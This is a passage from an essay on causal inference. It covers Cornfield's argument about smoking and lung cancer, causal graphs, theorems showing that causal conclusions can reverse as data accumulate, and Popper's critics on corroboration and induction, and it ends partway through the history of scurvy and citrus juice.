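r = [p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b]

If nobody without the factor gets cancer, b is zero and r equals p₁/p₀. If b is greater than zero, people without the factor also get cancer, at the same rate in both groups, which brings the two overall risks closer together and makes r smaller than p₁/p₀. So the factor must be at least r times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least r, because r can't be greater than a/b.

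The polluted well meets both conditions because r was only 2, while drinking from the well was four times as common among exposed people and multiplied the risk by 3.5. The link between smoking and cancer is much harder to explain this way. If 5 per cent of non-smokers had the cancer-prone constitution, at least 45 per cent of smokers would need to have it. For the constitution to explain the sixty-fold risk of heavy smokers, no more than 1 in 60 non-smokers could have it.

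Cornfield and colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Fisher had suggested genes in general, but no particular gene with anything like this strength. The argument doesn't prove that no such agent exists. In a commentary that Schield reproduces on a page about Cornfield, the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke stresses that such a confounder could exist, but that it is hard to think of a likely one. Candidates are easier to think of when the relative risk is smaller.

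Other evidence counted against the rival explanations. Joseph Berkson had argued that the way people entered the long-term studies could have made the non-smokers in them unusually healthy. As Zwahlen recounts, Cornfield and colleagues replied that the difference in death rates should then have shrunk as the studies went on. Instead, the association with lung cancer grew stronger.

Among the doctors Hill and Doll followed, yearly deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 were 7 for non-smokers, and 47, 86 and 166 for light, moderate and heavy smokers. Those who had given up had a lower risk, especially if they had stopped ten or more years before. People's genes don't change when they stop smoking. A defender of Fisher could reply that people who manage to stop have different genes from people who don't, and that light smokers have different genes from heavy smokers, but these are extra assumptions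 and each needs its own evidence.

Zwahlen says that Cornfield and colleagues could not truly refute every objection, and compares their reasoning to Bayes' theorem because they weighed how likely each piece of evidence was under each explanation. Fisher was right that an association alone leaves several explanations open, but wrong to treat them as though they remained about equally plausible. In its *General Remarks*, the International Agency for Research on Cancer considers the causal claim to have been "reliably established during the 1950s", without a randomised trial.

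### Causal graphs

Causal graphs make it possible to work out which causal explanations a given kind of data can distinguish. A graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, use two standard assumptions to connect graphs with data:

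- The Markov condition: among cases where a variable's direct causes have the same values, the variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects.
- Faithfulness: the data contain no independence except those that the graph implies. For example, two influences never cancel exactly.

Suppose swamps (X) breed mosquitoes (Y), and mosquitoes spread malaria (Z). Swampy districts then have more malaria. But among districts with the same number of mosquitoes, swampy ones have no more malaria than the others. Two other causal graphs imply the same pattern, one in which Y causes both X and Z, and one in which Z causes Y and Y causes X.

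The pattern is different when X and Z both cause Y. Short circuits and overturned stoves both cause house fires, and we can suppose they occur independently. But among houses that burned down, those without a short circuit are more likely to have had an overturned stove, because something must have started the fire.

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z where Y is the same | Does changing X change Z? |
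|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | Associated | Independent | Yes |
| X←Y→Z | Associated | Independent | No |
| X←Y←Z | Associated | Independent | No |
| X→Y←Z | Independent | Associated | No |

The first three graphs fit exactly the same data. By the Markov condition, the probability of any combination of values x, y and z is:

- for X→Y→Z: P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y)
- for X←Y→Z: P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y)
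- for X←Y←Z: P(z) × P(y | z) × P(x | y)

All three products equal P(x, y) × P(y, z) / P(y). The three graphs can therefore produce exactly the same frequencies, so even an infinite sample could not distinguish them without further assumptions. An experiment that changes X could distinguish the first graph from the other two, because the change would affect Z only in the first.

Observation can refute some graphs. If X and Z are associated overall, X→Y←Z is false. If they are associated among cases with the same value of Y, then X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z are all false. These refutations assume only the Markov condition, but concluding that a particular graph is true also requires faithfulness.

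Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the general rule, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same "unshielded collisions". In an unshielded collision, arrows from two variables meet at a third, and no arrow joins the first two.

This rule sometimes lets investigators find the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose the data reveal the collision X→Y←Z, and a fourth variable, W, is joined only to Y. If W caused Y, its arrow would collide with the arrow from X, and the data would show a different pattern. So Y must cause W. Besides the observed frequencies, this inference depends on the Markov condition, faithfulness and the assumption that no confounder has been left out.

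### How a causal conclusion can keep reversing

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that conclusions about the direction of causation can reverse as data accumulate, even if nobody makes a mistake. Their theorem is about "consistent" methods. A method is consistent if, whatever the truth is, its chance of giving the right answer gets as close to certainty as anyone likes once the sample is large enough. The theorem assumes that:

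- the data are independent samples from observation, with no experiments
- the Markov condition and faithfulness hold
- the truth could be any network of a certain type, either linear networks with Gaussian noise (which follows the bell-shaped normal distribution) or networks of variables with a limited number of values
- some number *k* of the variables have no apparent connection with the others.

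For any causal conclusion that a consistent method reaches, there is a possible truth under which the method would reverse that conclusion *k* times as the sample grows. The chance of each reversal can be as close to certainty as anyone likes. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson see no practical limit on the number of reversals, because there are always more unmeasured variables.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

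1. Suppose a method has to decide whether an average is exactly zero. If it is, a consistent method will almost certainly answer "zero" at some sample size.
2. If the average is not zero but close enough to it, samples of that size will look almost the same. The method will almost certainly answer "zero" in this case too.
3. Because the method is consistent, it must almost certainly answer "not zero" at some larger sample size. It has to change its answer.
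4. A very weak arrow in a causal graph is hard to detect for the same reason. Start with a graph in which X causes Y, and add weak arrows until every pair of the connected variables is joined. The graph then has no unshielded collisions, so the opposite direction, Y→X, fits equally well.
5. Now take one of the unconnected variables, Z, and add an even weaker arrow from Z to X. No arrow joins Z and Y, so Z→X←Y is an unshielded collision, and only Y→X fits.
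6. Use another unconnected variable to reverse the direction again, and so on. If each new set of arrows is weak enough, the method reaches each conclusion before it can detect the evidence for the next.

An invented example with four variables shows one such reversal. A and B are independent and each has a variance of 1. The other two depend on them as follows, with Gaussian noise of variance 2 in Y and 0.5 in X:

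Y = A + noise

X = 0.5Y − 0.49A + 0.005B + noise

Here Y causes X. A raises X by 0.5 through Y and lowers it by 0.49 directly, so the correlation between A and X is only 0.01. The correlation between B and X is 0.005. In a sample of 1,000, correlations vary by about 0.03 by chance, so neither correlation is likely to be detected. A and X therefore look like independent causes of Y, and the method yields the false conclusion that X causes Y.

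With several million observations, both correlations become clear. A and X no longer appear independent, which removes the reason for the first conclusion. B is associated with X but not with Y, so the method infers the collision B→X←Y and correctly concludes that Y causes X.

The undetected links are tiny, but the correlation between X and Y is about 0.58, and mistaking which one causes the other could have serious consequences. Someone who trusted the first conclusion would expect raising X by one unit to raise Y by about one unit, but Y would not change. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson contrast this with a randomised trial, where an effect that a large enough sample fails to detect is too small to matter in practice.

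Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also tested four published search methods on simulated data from a fixed network, with 100 samples at each size. Three reversed their conclusions as the theorem predicts. The fourth dropped the true conclusion but was slow to switch to the false one until Kelly and Mayo-Wilson slightly changed the strengths of some of the network's arrows.

The theorem shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. Some researchers avoid them by assuming that influences never come close to cancelling. Genin objects in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* that such assumptions can rule out a large set of possible networks. Near-cancellation is also common in systems that regulate themselves. In a house with a good thermostat, cold weather lowers the indoor temperature directly but also raises it by triggering the heating, so indoor and outdoor temperatures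 may be almost unrelated.

Consistent methods of causal discovery cannot avoid some reversals, so Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prefer those that make no more than necessary. These methods choose the simplest graph, the one with the fewest arrows, until the data require another. A method that assumes a link before detecting it must withdraw the link if it never appears. This is a reason to prefer simple causal claims even if they are no more probable than complicated ones.

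### Verifiable, refutable, or decidable only in the limit

Whether we can avoid mistaking an effect for its cause depends partly on how the noise is distributed. Shimizu and colleagues showed in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* that observational data can reveal the whole causal structure if influences are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden confounders.

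Two dice roughly illustrate how data can sometimes show which variable is the cause. Let X be the score on one die, and let Y be X plus the score on another. The second score is the noise, and it can be anything from 1 to 6 whatever X is. In the other direction, the best guess for X is half of Y, and the noise is the error in that guess. The possible error depends on Y. If Y is 12, X must be 6, but if Y is 7, X can be anything from 1 to 6. The noise is therefore independent of the supposed cause only in the true direction. If both scores were Gaussian, the noise would look independent in both directions.

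Even when the complete probabilities would reveal the direction, investigators have only finite samples. Genin distinguishes three degrees of success:

| A question is | Are wrong answers improbable at every sample size? | Do investigators know in advance how large a sample they need? | Will the answer probably be right eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly decidable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decidable | Yes | No | Yes |
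| Decidable in the limit | No | No | Yes |

A method may also suspend judgement, which does not count as a wrong answer. If a question is decidable, a method can wait until the evidence is clear and will then rarely have to retract an answer. If the question is decidable only in the limit, the method must sometimes accept a high chance of error to reach the truth, and nobody can tell from its current answer whether it has reached it.

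Genin and Mayo-Wilson showed in 2020 that, under Shimizu and colleagues' assumptions, the direction of a causal arrow is decidable, though not uniformly. A method can therefore avoid repeatedly reversing its conclusion about the direction. But this result assumes that there is an arrow. Under the same assumptions, a causal connection is verifiable, meaning that a method can report one only on clear evidence and so keep the risk of a false alarm low. The absence of a connection is refutable but not verifiable, because a weak enough arrow looks like no arrow. This asymmetry makes it useful to test null hypotheses.

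If there may be hidden confounders, conclusions about causal direction can again reverse as the sample grows. Genin proves that, in this case, which of two variables causes the other is decidable only in the limit, even with non-Gaussian noise and faithfulness. Genin starts with a network in which one variable causes the other, then constructs a series of networks in which hidden factors affect both variables and the causation runs the other way. The data from these networks become more and more like the data from the first, so no sample size is large enough to distinguish the first network from all the others. Without faithfulness, even complete knowledge of the probabilities would not determine the direction.

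However, Genin also finds that in this setting the need for a hidden confounder is verifiable, because some data can't arise without one. The claim that there is none is therefore refutable. This partly answers Ward's complaint that investigators cannot test this assumption, but only under further assumptions about linear influences and the shape of the noise. A claim that there are exactly, say, three hidden variables is neither verifiable nor refutable.

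The direction of causation becomes decidable again if we also assume limits on the number of hidden variables and the strength of influences, and that no combination of the noise terms contains an independent Gaussian part. The last assumption is more plausible than it sounds, because quantities with an upper or lower limit, such as body mass, have no such part. Sanjaroon and Ramazi (2025), in *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise*, give conditions under which the causal model can still be identified when only some of the noise is Gaussian.

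The results for non-Gaussian noise would not have helped much with smoking, because they concern quantities that vary continuously, and people either get lung cancer or don't. Such data are closer to the networks in the flipping theorem, whose variables take a limited number of values. More generally, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross validating causal discovery via leave one variable out*, report that decades of work on causal discovery have produced some interesting successes but no widely celebrated practical breakthrough. They think this is partly, perhaps mainly, because researchers find it hard to judge which methods work.

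## Whether it is rational to accept a causal claim until it is refuted

Doctors, officials and engineers often have to choose between causal claims long before the data can show which is true. According to the thesis, they should accept a causal claim until someone refutes it. Whether this is a good rule depends first on what "accept" means.

### Believing a claim, using it and keeping it under test

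Accepting a claim can mean believing that it is true, using it as a basis for action, or keeping it as the best-tested candidate while testing continues. A person can do one of these without the others. During the Hamburg epidemic of 1892, residents who thought Koch was probably wrong about cholera still had good reason to boil their water, because boiling took little effort and cholera could kill them.

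The same evidence can be enough to act on a causal claim for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a precaution involves a loss of *c* and prevents a loss of *L* if the claim is true. On average, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of the claim is greater than *c*/*L*. If boiling water is a loss of 1 unit and catching cholera is a loss of 100, a probability just over 1 per cent is enough. An operation that would do nine times as much harm if a claim were false as good if it were true needs a probability above 90 per cent.

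People should stop believing a claim is true once it is refuted, but they may still have reason to use it. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, points out that engineers and navigators confidently use formulae they know to be false, because the formulae are excellent approximations. Banegas, Rodríguez Artalejo and del Rey Calero (2000), in *Popper y el problema de la inducción en epidemiología*, go further and say that scientists should never abandon a well-tested theory, even a refuted one, until they have a better one. This is sensible advice about a theory of gravity, but doctors who learn that a treatment does not work should stop giving it, even if they have no replacement.

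### What corroboration measures

For Popper, accepting a theory meant keeping the best-tested candidate. He wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that it is not enough for a theory to be unfalsified, because "nothing is easier" than to construct theories that fit all the accepted observations. A theory is corroborated by passing tests it could easily have failed.

How many tests a theory has passed therefore matters less than how severe they were. Far more people have seen a black crow than have measured the charge of an electron. Yet Popper judged the physicist Robert Millikan's figure for that charge better corroborated than "all crows are black", because an exact figure is much easier to contradict. Repeating a test that a theory has already passed several times adds little corroboration, but success in a new field can add a great deal.

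In a footnote to the published version of his 1953 lecture on conjectures and refutations, Popper gave a formula for the degree to which evidence E corroborates a claim H:

C(H, E) = [P(E | H) − P(E)] / [P(E | H) − P(H and E) + P(E)]

The result is −1 if E refutes H, zero if H makes no difference to the probability of E, and never more than 1. In the swamp test, the gas and mosquito theories each started with a probability of 0.4 and the fall in malaria had a probability of 0.85, so each theory scores (1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.4 + 0.85), or about 0.10. In the mosquito-proof hut test, if each theory starts at 0.5 and the people inside stay well, the mosquito theory scores about 0.42 and the gas theory about −0.73.

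Popper would not have given either theory a starting probability of 0.5, since he thought universal laws have probability zero. His formula can still give such a law a high degree of corroboration. If a law implies an observation that had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and the observation occurs, the law's corroboration is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, while its probability remains zero. He added that no formula could capture corroboration completely, because the evidence has to come from a sincere attempt to refute the claim.

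A theory's degree of corroboration is always relative to a date. The observations people had accepted by 1800 corroborated Newton's theory extremely well, and those they had accepted by 1920 corroborated it much less, though the theory did not change from true to false in between. Popper called the degree of corroboration "a critical report on the quality of past performance" and said that nobody could use it to predict future performance. He had to say this to be consistent, because if passing tests were a reason to expect further success, it would be an inductive reason, and he agreed with Hume that there are none.

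### Salmon's argument

Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, argues that this leaves Popper unable to explain why anyone should act on scientific theories. He begins with a true story in which a physicist on an aeroplane predicted that a boy's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated, and a stewardess bet that it would not. The balloon moved forward. As a test of the theory that every loose object in the cabin would move backwards, a false prediction might have been just as informative. But the physicist was also betting, and anyone who bets on a prediction needs it to come true.

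Salmon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting rationally often requires a reason to prefer one prediction to another.
2. Reports of past observations imply nothing about the future by themselves, so a prediction also needs a general claim as a premise.
3. Many general claims fit all the past observations but lead to different predictions.
4. Popper tells people to choose the best corroborated of these claims.
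5. By his own account, corroboration reports only past performance and implies nothing about future performance.
6. So corroboration gives no reason to prefer one prediction to another, unless people may infer future success from past success, which is induction.

Salmon complains that Popper has supplied no rational basis for the preference, not even one that falls short of certainty. The complaint applies to more than bets over bottles of Scotch. Before scientists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, they had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction, and they could not wait for a refutation.

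Popper answered that theories imply predictions but statements about how well they are corroborated do not. Salmon grants this. But the notice "No smoking, please" does not imply anything about the future either, and it can still affect whether people smoke. Similarly, the instruction to act on the best-corroborated theory determines which predictions people will trust. Popper therefore needs to justify the instruction, even if the corroboration reports it draws on are only about the past.

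### Replies from Popper and his allies

The philosopher John Watkins imagined someone who must act on one of two incompatible hypotheses, with the same amount at stake either way. Watkins thought it rational to choose the better corroborated one, since the person "has nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that the person could toss a coin, or count the characters in each hypothesis and choose the shorter. Watkins presumably meant that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing. But even if every other basis is irrational, it does not follow that corroboration is a rational one.

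Popper distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. He held that people should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is reliable. But people have to choose, so they should prefer the best-tested one, since he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answered that a sceptic could defend predicting from fortune cookies in the same way, because if no method of prediction has any rational support, no method is more rational than using fortune cookies.

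Popper's next reply was about decisions instead of theories. He argued that a rational person wants a proposal to survive criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories available. A plan to prevent malaria by burning incense, for example, would not survive criticism from anyone who knew about mosquitoes. Popper anticipated the question of why critics should use modern medicine and not phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and answered that they should use critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. But this only raises Salmon's question about the methods. The objection to burning incense is good only if mosquitoes will still carry malaria this summer, and on Popper's view the mosquito theory's past survival of criticism implies nothing about this summer.

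Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence came from his realism. Popper thought that anyone who believes in an external world must believe that it contains regularities, which sounds like the uniformity principle. He had written in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that he shared this faith in regularities, and that without it "practical action is hardly conceivable". Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) replies that realism is itself only a conjecture, which people should keep for as long as it withstands criticism. That may clear Popper of claiming to have inferred regularities from experience, but it does not answer Salmon, because believing that there are some regularities gives nobody a reason to think that a particular drug will go on lowering fevers.

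David Miller took a more radical position in *Critical Rationalism* (1994). He argued that there are never good reasons for a prediction and that people do not need any. On his view, arguments can be used only to criticise. People act on a theory because they conjecture that it is true, and they are rational if they have exposed it to criticism and would give it up if it failed. This is the most consistent of the replies, because it does not try to derive trust from corroboration, but it sets a very low standard. Someone could conjecture that a drug "lowraises" fever, meaning that it lowers fever before 2100 and raises it from then on, and could expose this claim to every available test. By this standard, that person would be as rational in refusing the drug in 2100 as a neighbour who conjectured that it always lowers fever would be in taking it.

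Lakatos, who admired Popper, pleaded with him in a 1974 essay to accept a "whiff" of inductivism. Without it, he argued, Popper's rules are like the rules of a game. They determine which theory is winning, but nothing connects winning with being closer to the truth. Lakatos proposed adding a conjecture that the better-corroborated theory is generally closer to the truth. Nobody could prove it, but it would explain why the game is worth playing and why people should consult the winning theories before building a bridge. In his reply, Popper allowed that there might be a whiff of inductivism in his assumption that reality is in some respects similar to how science describes it.

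Lakatos's principle is the smallest addition that would answer Salmon, and it shows how little the two sides need to disagree about. It does not answer Hume, since its only defence is the past success of well-tested theories, and Salmon's argument does not answer him either. Someone convinced by both Hume and Salmon could conclude that no prediction is rational, but Popper did not want to say that. In a 1972 note he called acting on the best-tested theory "risky but rational". Anyone who agrees with him has to accept a form of induction, in which passing severe tests is some reason to expect future success.

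### Too many unrefuted claims

Accepting every claim until someone refutes it also means accepting far too many claims. If somebody invented a cure this morning, the claim that it works is unrefuted because nobody has tried it. Testing does not solve the problem. Suppose a drug has lowered fever in everyone who has taken it. Claims that agree about all those patients can still differ about the next ten. For each of the ten, a claim can imply that the drug will lower the fever or that it will raise it, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, claims. The evidence has refuted none of them, although half imply that the next patient's fever will rise.

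There are 1,024 possible claims about exactly which of the next ten patients a treatment will help. No two of them can both be true, yet someone who accepted every unrefuted claim would have to accept them all. Each claim is falsifiable, and the next patient's outcome will refute half of them. After ten patients, only one will be left. But that claim can be extended to the following ten patients in 1,024 ways, so there will again be 1,024 unrefuted claims.

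Popper's measure of corroboration gives all these claims the same score if they all start with probability zero, as he thought laws do, because they all imply the same results for past patients. Popper would have called most of them ad hoc, and he preferred simple theories because they are easier to test. But each of these claims makes an equally definite prediction about every patient. "The drug lowers fever in everyone" is simpler than a claim with a list of exceptions, but its simplicity helps the next patient only if simpler claims are more likely to be right about that patient.

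Banegas and colleagues, who side with Popper, discuss a more realistic example. Researchers have found in several countries that people with high cholesterol have more coronary heart disease. This fits the claim that the connection holds everywhere, but it fits equally well the claim that the connection holds in those countries and runs the other way in places, age groups or circumstances that nobody has studied. Banegas and colleagues still advise doctors to act on the first claim. They say the second would need some special explanation and would conflict with other well-corroborated theories, such as those about how certain fats oxidise in the body.

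These are good reasons, but they are hard to defend without induction. Researchers have also tested the theories about fats on only some people. If those theories are not reliable for people nobody has studied, conflicting with them is no objection to a claim about such people. Banegas and colleagues come close to admitting the need for induction when they write that a well-corroborated theory very probably resembles the truth, in that it agrees with some of the facts, because its success is unlikely to be an accident. If this resemblance covers only facts already observed, it gives no reason to expect the theory to hold for the next patient.

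So the rule should at least also require that a claim has passed tests its serious rivals would probably have failed, and that there is some reason not to take the other rivals seriously. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon makes a similar point about theory choice in general. Deducing a prediction from a hypothesis and finding that it comes true is not enough, so scientists must be using further considerations, which Salmon uses Bayes' theorem to include. For the drug, the further consideration is background knowledge, learned from experience, that also counts against "lowraises".

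### Knowing without proof

Fallibilism is the view that a person can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce named it in the nineteenth century, and most philosophers who write about knowledge now hold some version of it. The main argument for it is that if knowledge required proof, nobody would know that bread nourishes or that a fall from a high roof is dangerous.

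Popper used the word "know" more strictly than fallibilists do. He wrote, "We do not know: we can only guess," because he took scientific knowledge in the traditional sense to require certainty. His disagreement with fallibilists is therefore partly about a word, since both agree that any scientific claim could turn out to be false. But "guess" suggests that the claim that mosquitoes carry malaria is no better supported than a stranger's hunch about tomorrow's weather. Popper did not believe that, and fallibilists can explain that it is wrong because there is far better evidence for the claim about mosquitoes.

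One objection to fallibilism is that it allows odd remarks. The philosopher David Lewis stressed that "I know that mosquitoes carry malaria, but perhaps they don't" sounds like a contradiction. A fallibilist can answer that "perhaps they don't" normally suggests the speaker has a particular doubt, so a speaker without one should not say it.

A ticket in a fair lottery of a million has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, but its holder does not seem to know that it will lose. People say that they know some causal claims in medicine, although few such claims are as probable as that. So knowledge cannot simply be a matter of high probability. A plausible difference is that the evidence about malaria comes from the insects, parasites and patients that the claim is about, whereas the ticket holder knows only how many tickets there are and would have the same evidence if the ticket were the winning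 one. Philosophers have not agreed on how to turn this difference into a general rule.

Nobody can know something false, however good the evidence for it. People who blamed malaria on bad air believed they knew its cause, but they did not. Knowing something and being confidently wrong about it may feel the same. Someone who accepts 1,000 independent causal claims, each with a 99 per cent probability of being true, should expect about ten to be false, and the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. That person can reasonably believe each claim while also believing that some of them are false.

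The philosopher Isaac Levi described a stronger kind of acceptance in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). A person who fully accepts a claim does not treat its being false as a serious possibility, and uses it as a premise in deciding what to do and in investigating other questions. For example, an engineer who fully accepts that germs cause disease designs a hospital's water supply without allowing for the possibility that germs are harmless. But Levi distinguished being certain of a claim from being committed to it for ever. The engineer may later have good reason to give the claim up, such as an observation that contradicts it, or a promising rival that should be examined without assuming from the start that the rival is false.

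People who fully accept a claim may dismiss true reports that contradict it, as one of Popper's examples illustrates. People around the ancient Mediterranean were sure that the sun rises and sets every day. When the traveller Pytheas of Massalia described a northern land where it shone at midnight, they called him a liar, and Popper notes that this reputation lasted for centuries. Levi's view allows people to start by assuming that such a traveller is wrong, but requires them to reopen the question if they have good reason to, such as several independent travellers reporting the same thing.

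Levi's account describes well how people use most of the causal claims they accept, but it is less convincing when the stakes are extreme. Someone who gave no weight to the possibility that mosquitoes are harmless should be willing to bet a fortune against a penny that they are harmful. Most people would refuse, which suggests that even very secure claims have a small probability of being false, and that this probability matters when enough depends on the claim.

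### The dispute among epidemiologists

Epidemiologists argued about these questions for more than twenty years, because their subject consists largely of causal claims that nobody can test by experiment. Banegas and colleagues trace the debate to a 1975 article in which Carol Buck recommended Popper's philosophy to other epidemiologists. There had been some earlier debate, but it centred less on Popper. Malcolm Maclure defended Popperian refutation in a 1985 article.

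Jacobsen (1976), in *Against Popperized Epidemiology*, replied to Buck's recommendation within a year. He argued that earlier philosophers had put forward the most constructive parts of Popper's thought, and that epidemiologists had been using them without giving up inductive reasoning. He thought Popper's contempt for induction was particularly harmful in a field that depends on statistical inference. He also suggested that confusing deductive with inductive logic might help explain a common fallacy about correlations between three variables. One such mistake is to infer that if A is correlated with B, and B with C, then A must be correlated with C. It is valid to deduce that all A's are C's if all A's are B's and all B's are C's. But if the correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.6, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

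Karhausen (1995) continued the attack in *The Poverty of Popperian Epidemiology*. In 1998 Sander Greenland asked how much of the dispute was about substance and how much about words. According to Banegas and colleagues, Greenland considered Popper's concept of induction strange and thought it had little to do with the real discussion. For Greenland, probabilistic induction means using Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of hypotheses. Every step of that calculation is a deduction, so someone who objects only to invalid inferences has no reason to reject it.

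Banegas and colleagues answer that Greenland has confused the theorem with its use. Bayes' theorem is deductive, but anyone who uses it to give a probability to a universal hypothesis is making a claim about cases that nobody has observed. They are right. Greenland's defence still relies on induction in the starting probabilities, which have to treat studied patients as a guide to unstudied ones.

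Banegas and colleagues' own account has a similar weak point. Epidemiologists often judge whether an association is causal by asking, for example, whether different studies agree and whether the effect is biologically plausible. Mervyn Susser regarded agreement between studies as a clear case of inductive support. Banegas and colleagues call it a rule of method, since each new study is another chance to discover an error. On their view, researchers examine the data and then decide whether to accept a causal claim provisionally, rather than inferring it from the data. But a decision to warn the public about cholesterol needs reasons that apply to people outside the studies. The warning would be arbitrary without such reasons, and relying on them is what other people call induction.

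Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, as Greenland suspected. Both sides think that causal claims cannot be proved, that researchers should look hard for errors, and that doctors must sometimes act before the evidence is complete. Banegas and colleagues believe that giving up induction makes researchers humbler, but some researchers who accept induction are humble too. Rothman and Greenland report that philosophers have found flaws or practical limitations in every philosophy of causal inference, and conclude that the roles of logic, belief and observation remain unsettled.

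There is also a real disagreement about whether hypotheses can have probabilities. Banegas and colleagues allow researchers to calculate how probable the data are if a hypothesis is true, but not how probable the hypothesis is given the data. This matters to patients because, when few of the drugs tested work, a doctor needs the second probability to judge whether a drug that passed its trial is likely to be useless.

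### Norton's case from climate science and evolution

Norton thinks the best way to learn how scientists support their conclusions is to see what they do when others attack those conclusions. One of his examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research for governments. Its 2021 report on the physical science is nearly 2,400 pages long and draws on more than 14,000 publications. Norton found Popper's name in it once, in a sentence that lists falsifiability among five scientific values.

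The IPCC instead grades its confidence in its findings on a five-step scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Where possible it also gives a probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. The IPCC considers it "extremely likely" that human influence is the main cause of the warming of the upper ocean since the 1970s, and "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Popper said that scientists do not seriously hold that their theories can be true or verified, but these scientists plainly hold that some causal claims are true.

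Norton's other example is a defence of evolution that the US National Academy of Sciences published in 2008. Opponents of evolution had used Popper's criterion to argue that the theory is unscientific because it makes few predictions. The Academy responded by giving prominence to *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals that biologists had predicted. But it hardly mentioned predictions when it set out the evidence. It argued from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA that species have evolved from common ancestors, and wrote that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred.

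A follower of Popper can answer that what justifies scientists' conclusions may differ from how they describe their reasoning, so counting how often they use the word "prediction" shows little. DNA sequences could have contradicted the family tree that biologists had drawn from anatomy, so the comparison was a severe test even if nobody called it one. Climate scientists have also refuted rivals to the claim that human activity caused the recent warming. If a brighter sun had caused it, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the lower, but it cooled. On this reading, the IPCC's compilation of evidence is a record of tests that one explanation passed and others failed.

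This is a fair answer to the charge that scientists ignore Popper's method, and it fits much of the evidence in both examples. Norton has two further objections that are harder to meet. The first is that corroboration depends on induction. Popper counted a successful prediction as corroboration only if it was risky, meaning that people without the theory should have expected something else. Manson's experiment was risky only because past experience had led people to expect no malaria in London. If past experience is no guide to the future, nobody can tell which tests are risky. Popper could call the expectation another conjecture that critics have accepted for now, but then the riskiness of the test also depends on a conjecture.

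Norton's second objection applies Salmon's argument to climate policy. The IPCC wants governments to act on its forecasts, but they would have little reason to do so if it could tell them only that nobody had yet refuted the underlying theory. A Popperian might reply that governments need only reject bad proposals, and that doing nothing is a proposal that has not survived criticism. But the main criticism of doing nothing is that further emissions will cause further warming, which is itself a forecast. The claim that carbon dioxide has trapped heat until now but will stop doing so next year fits every measurement so far. To reject it, a government has to treat the past behaviour of carbon dioxide as evidence of its future behaviour.

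## How four medical causal claims were revised

Doctors act on causal claims that nobody can prove, and sometimes have to revise them. They have revised the claims that citrus juice prevents scurvy, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers, that hormone therapy protects women's hearts, and that beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack. Doctors gave up the claim about citrus juice even though it was true.

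### Scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums recede, the teeth loosen, sores open on the skin, and without treatment the patient dies. Sailors who lived for months on salt meat and biscuits were especially likely to get it. According to *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases*, many of Vasco da Gama's men were ill off the coast of Africa in 1498 when they had the chance to buy oranges from traders. Six days later, the record of the voyage noted that all the sick had recovered.

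Such experiences led to the claim that citrus juice prevents and cures scurvy. In 1747, James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, tested whether citrus cures the disease. According to the history *Scurvy*, Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy with their food. The pair who got oranges and lemons improved by far the most, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. Two patients is a very small sample, but the other ten had the same disease on the same ship and did not recover as well, so time alone was an unlikely explanation.

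Other foods also seemed to work. James Cook relied on sauerkraut, which contains some vitamin C, and reported after his voyage of 1772–75 that none of his 112 sailors had died of scurvy. Naval surgeons still argued for citrus. Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, wanted the navy to supply preserved lime or lemon juice, and noted that a Dutch ship captured in 1782 had carried more than 1,200 gallons of it. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to the whole fleet in 1795, 48 years after Lind's experiment, and scurvy soon became rare in the fleet.

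Nobody knew which ingredient of citrus juice cured scurvy. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800), the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported that crystals of citric acid had worked as well as the freshest fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so it could not have cured the disease. Trotter was writing from Plymouth Dock, and patients in port could usually get fresh food, which may explain the recoveries.

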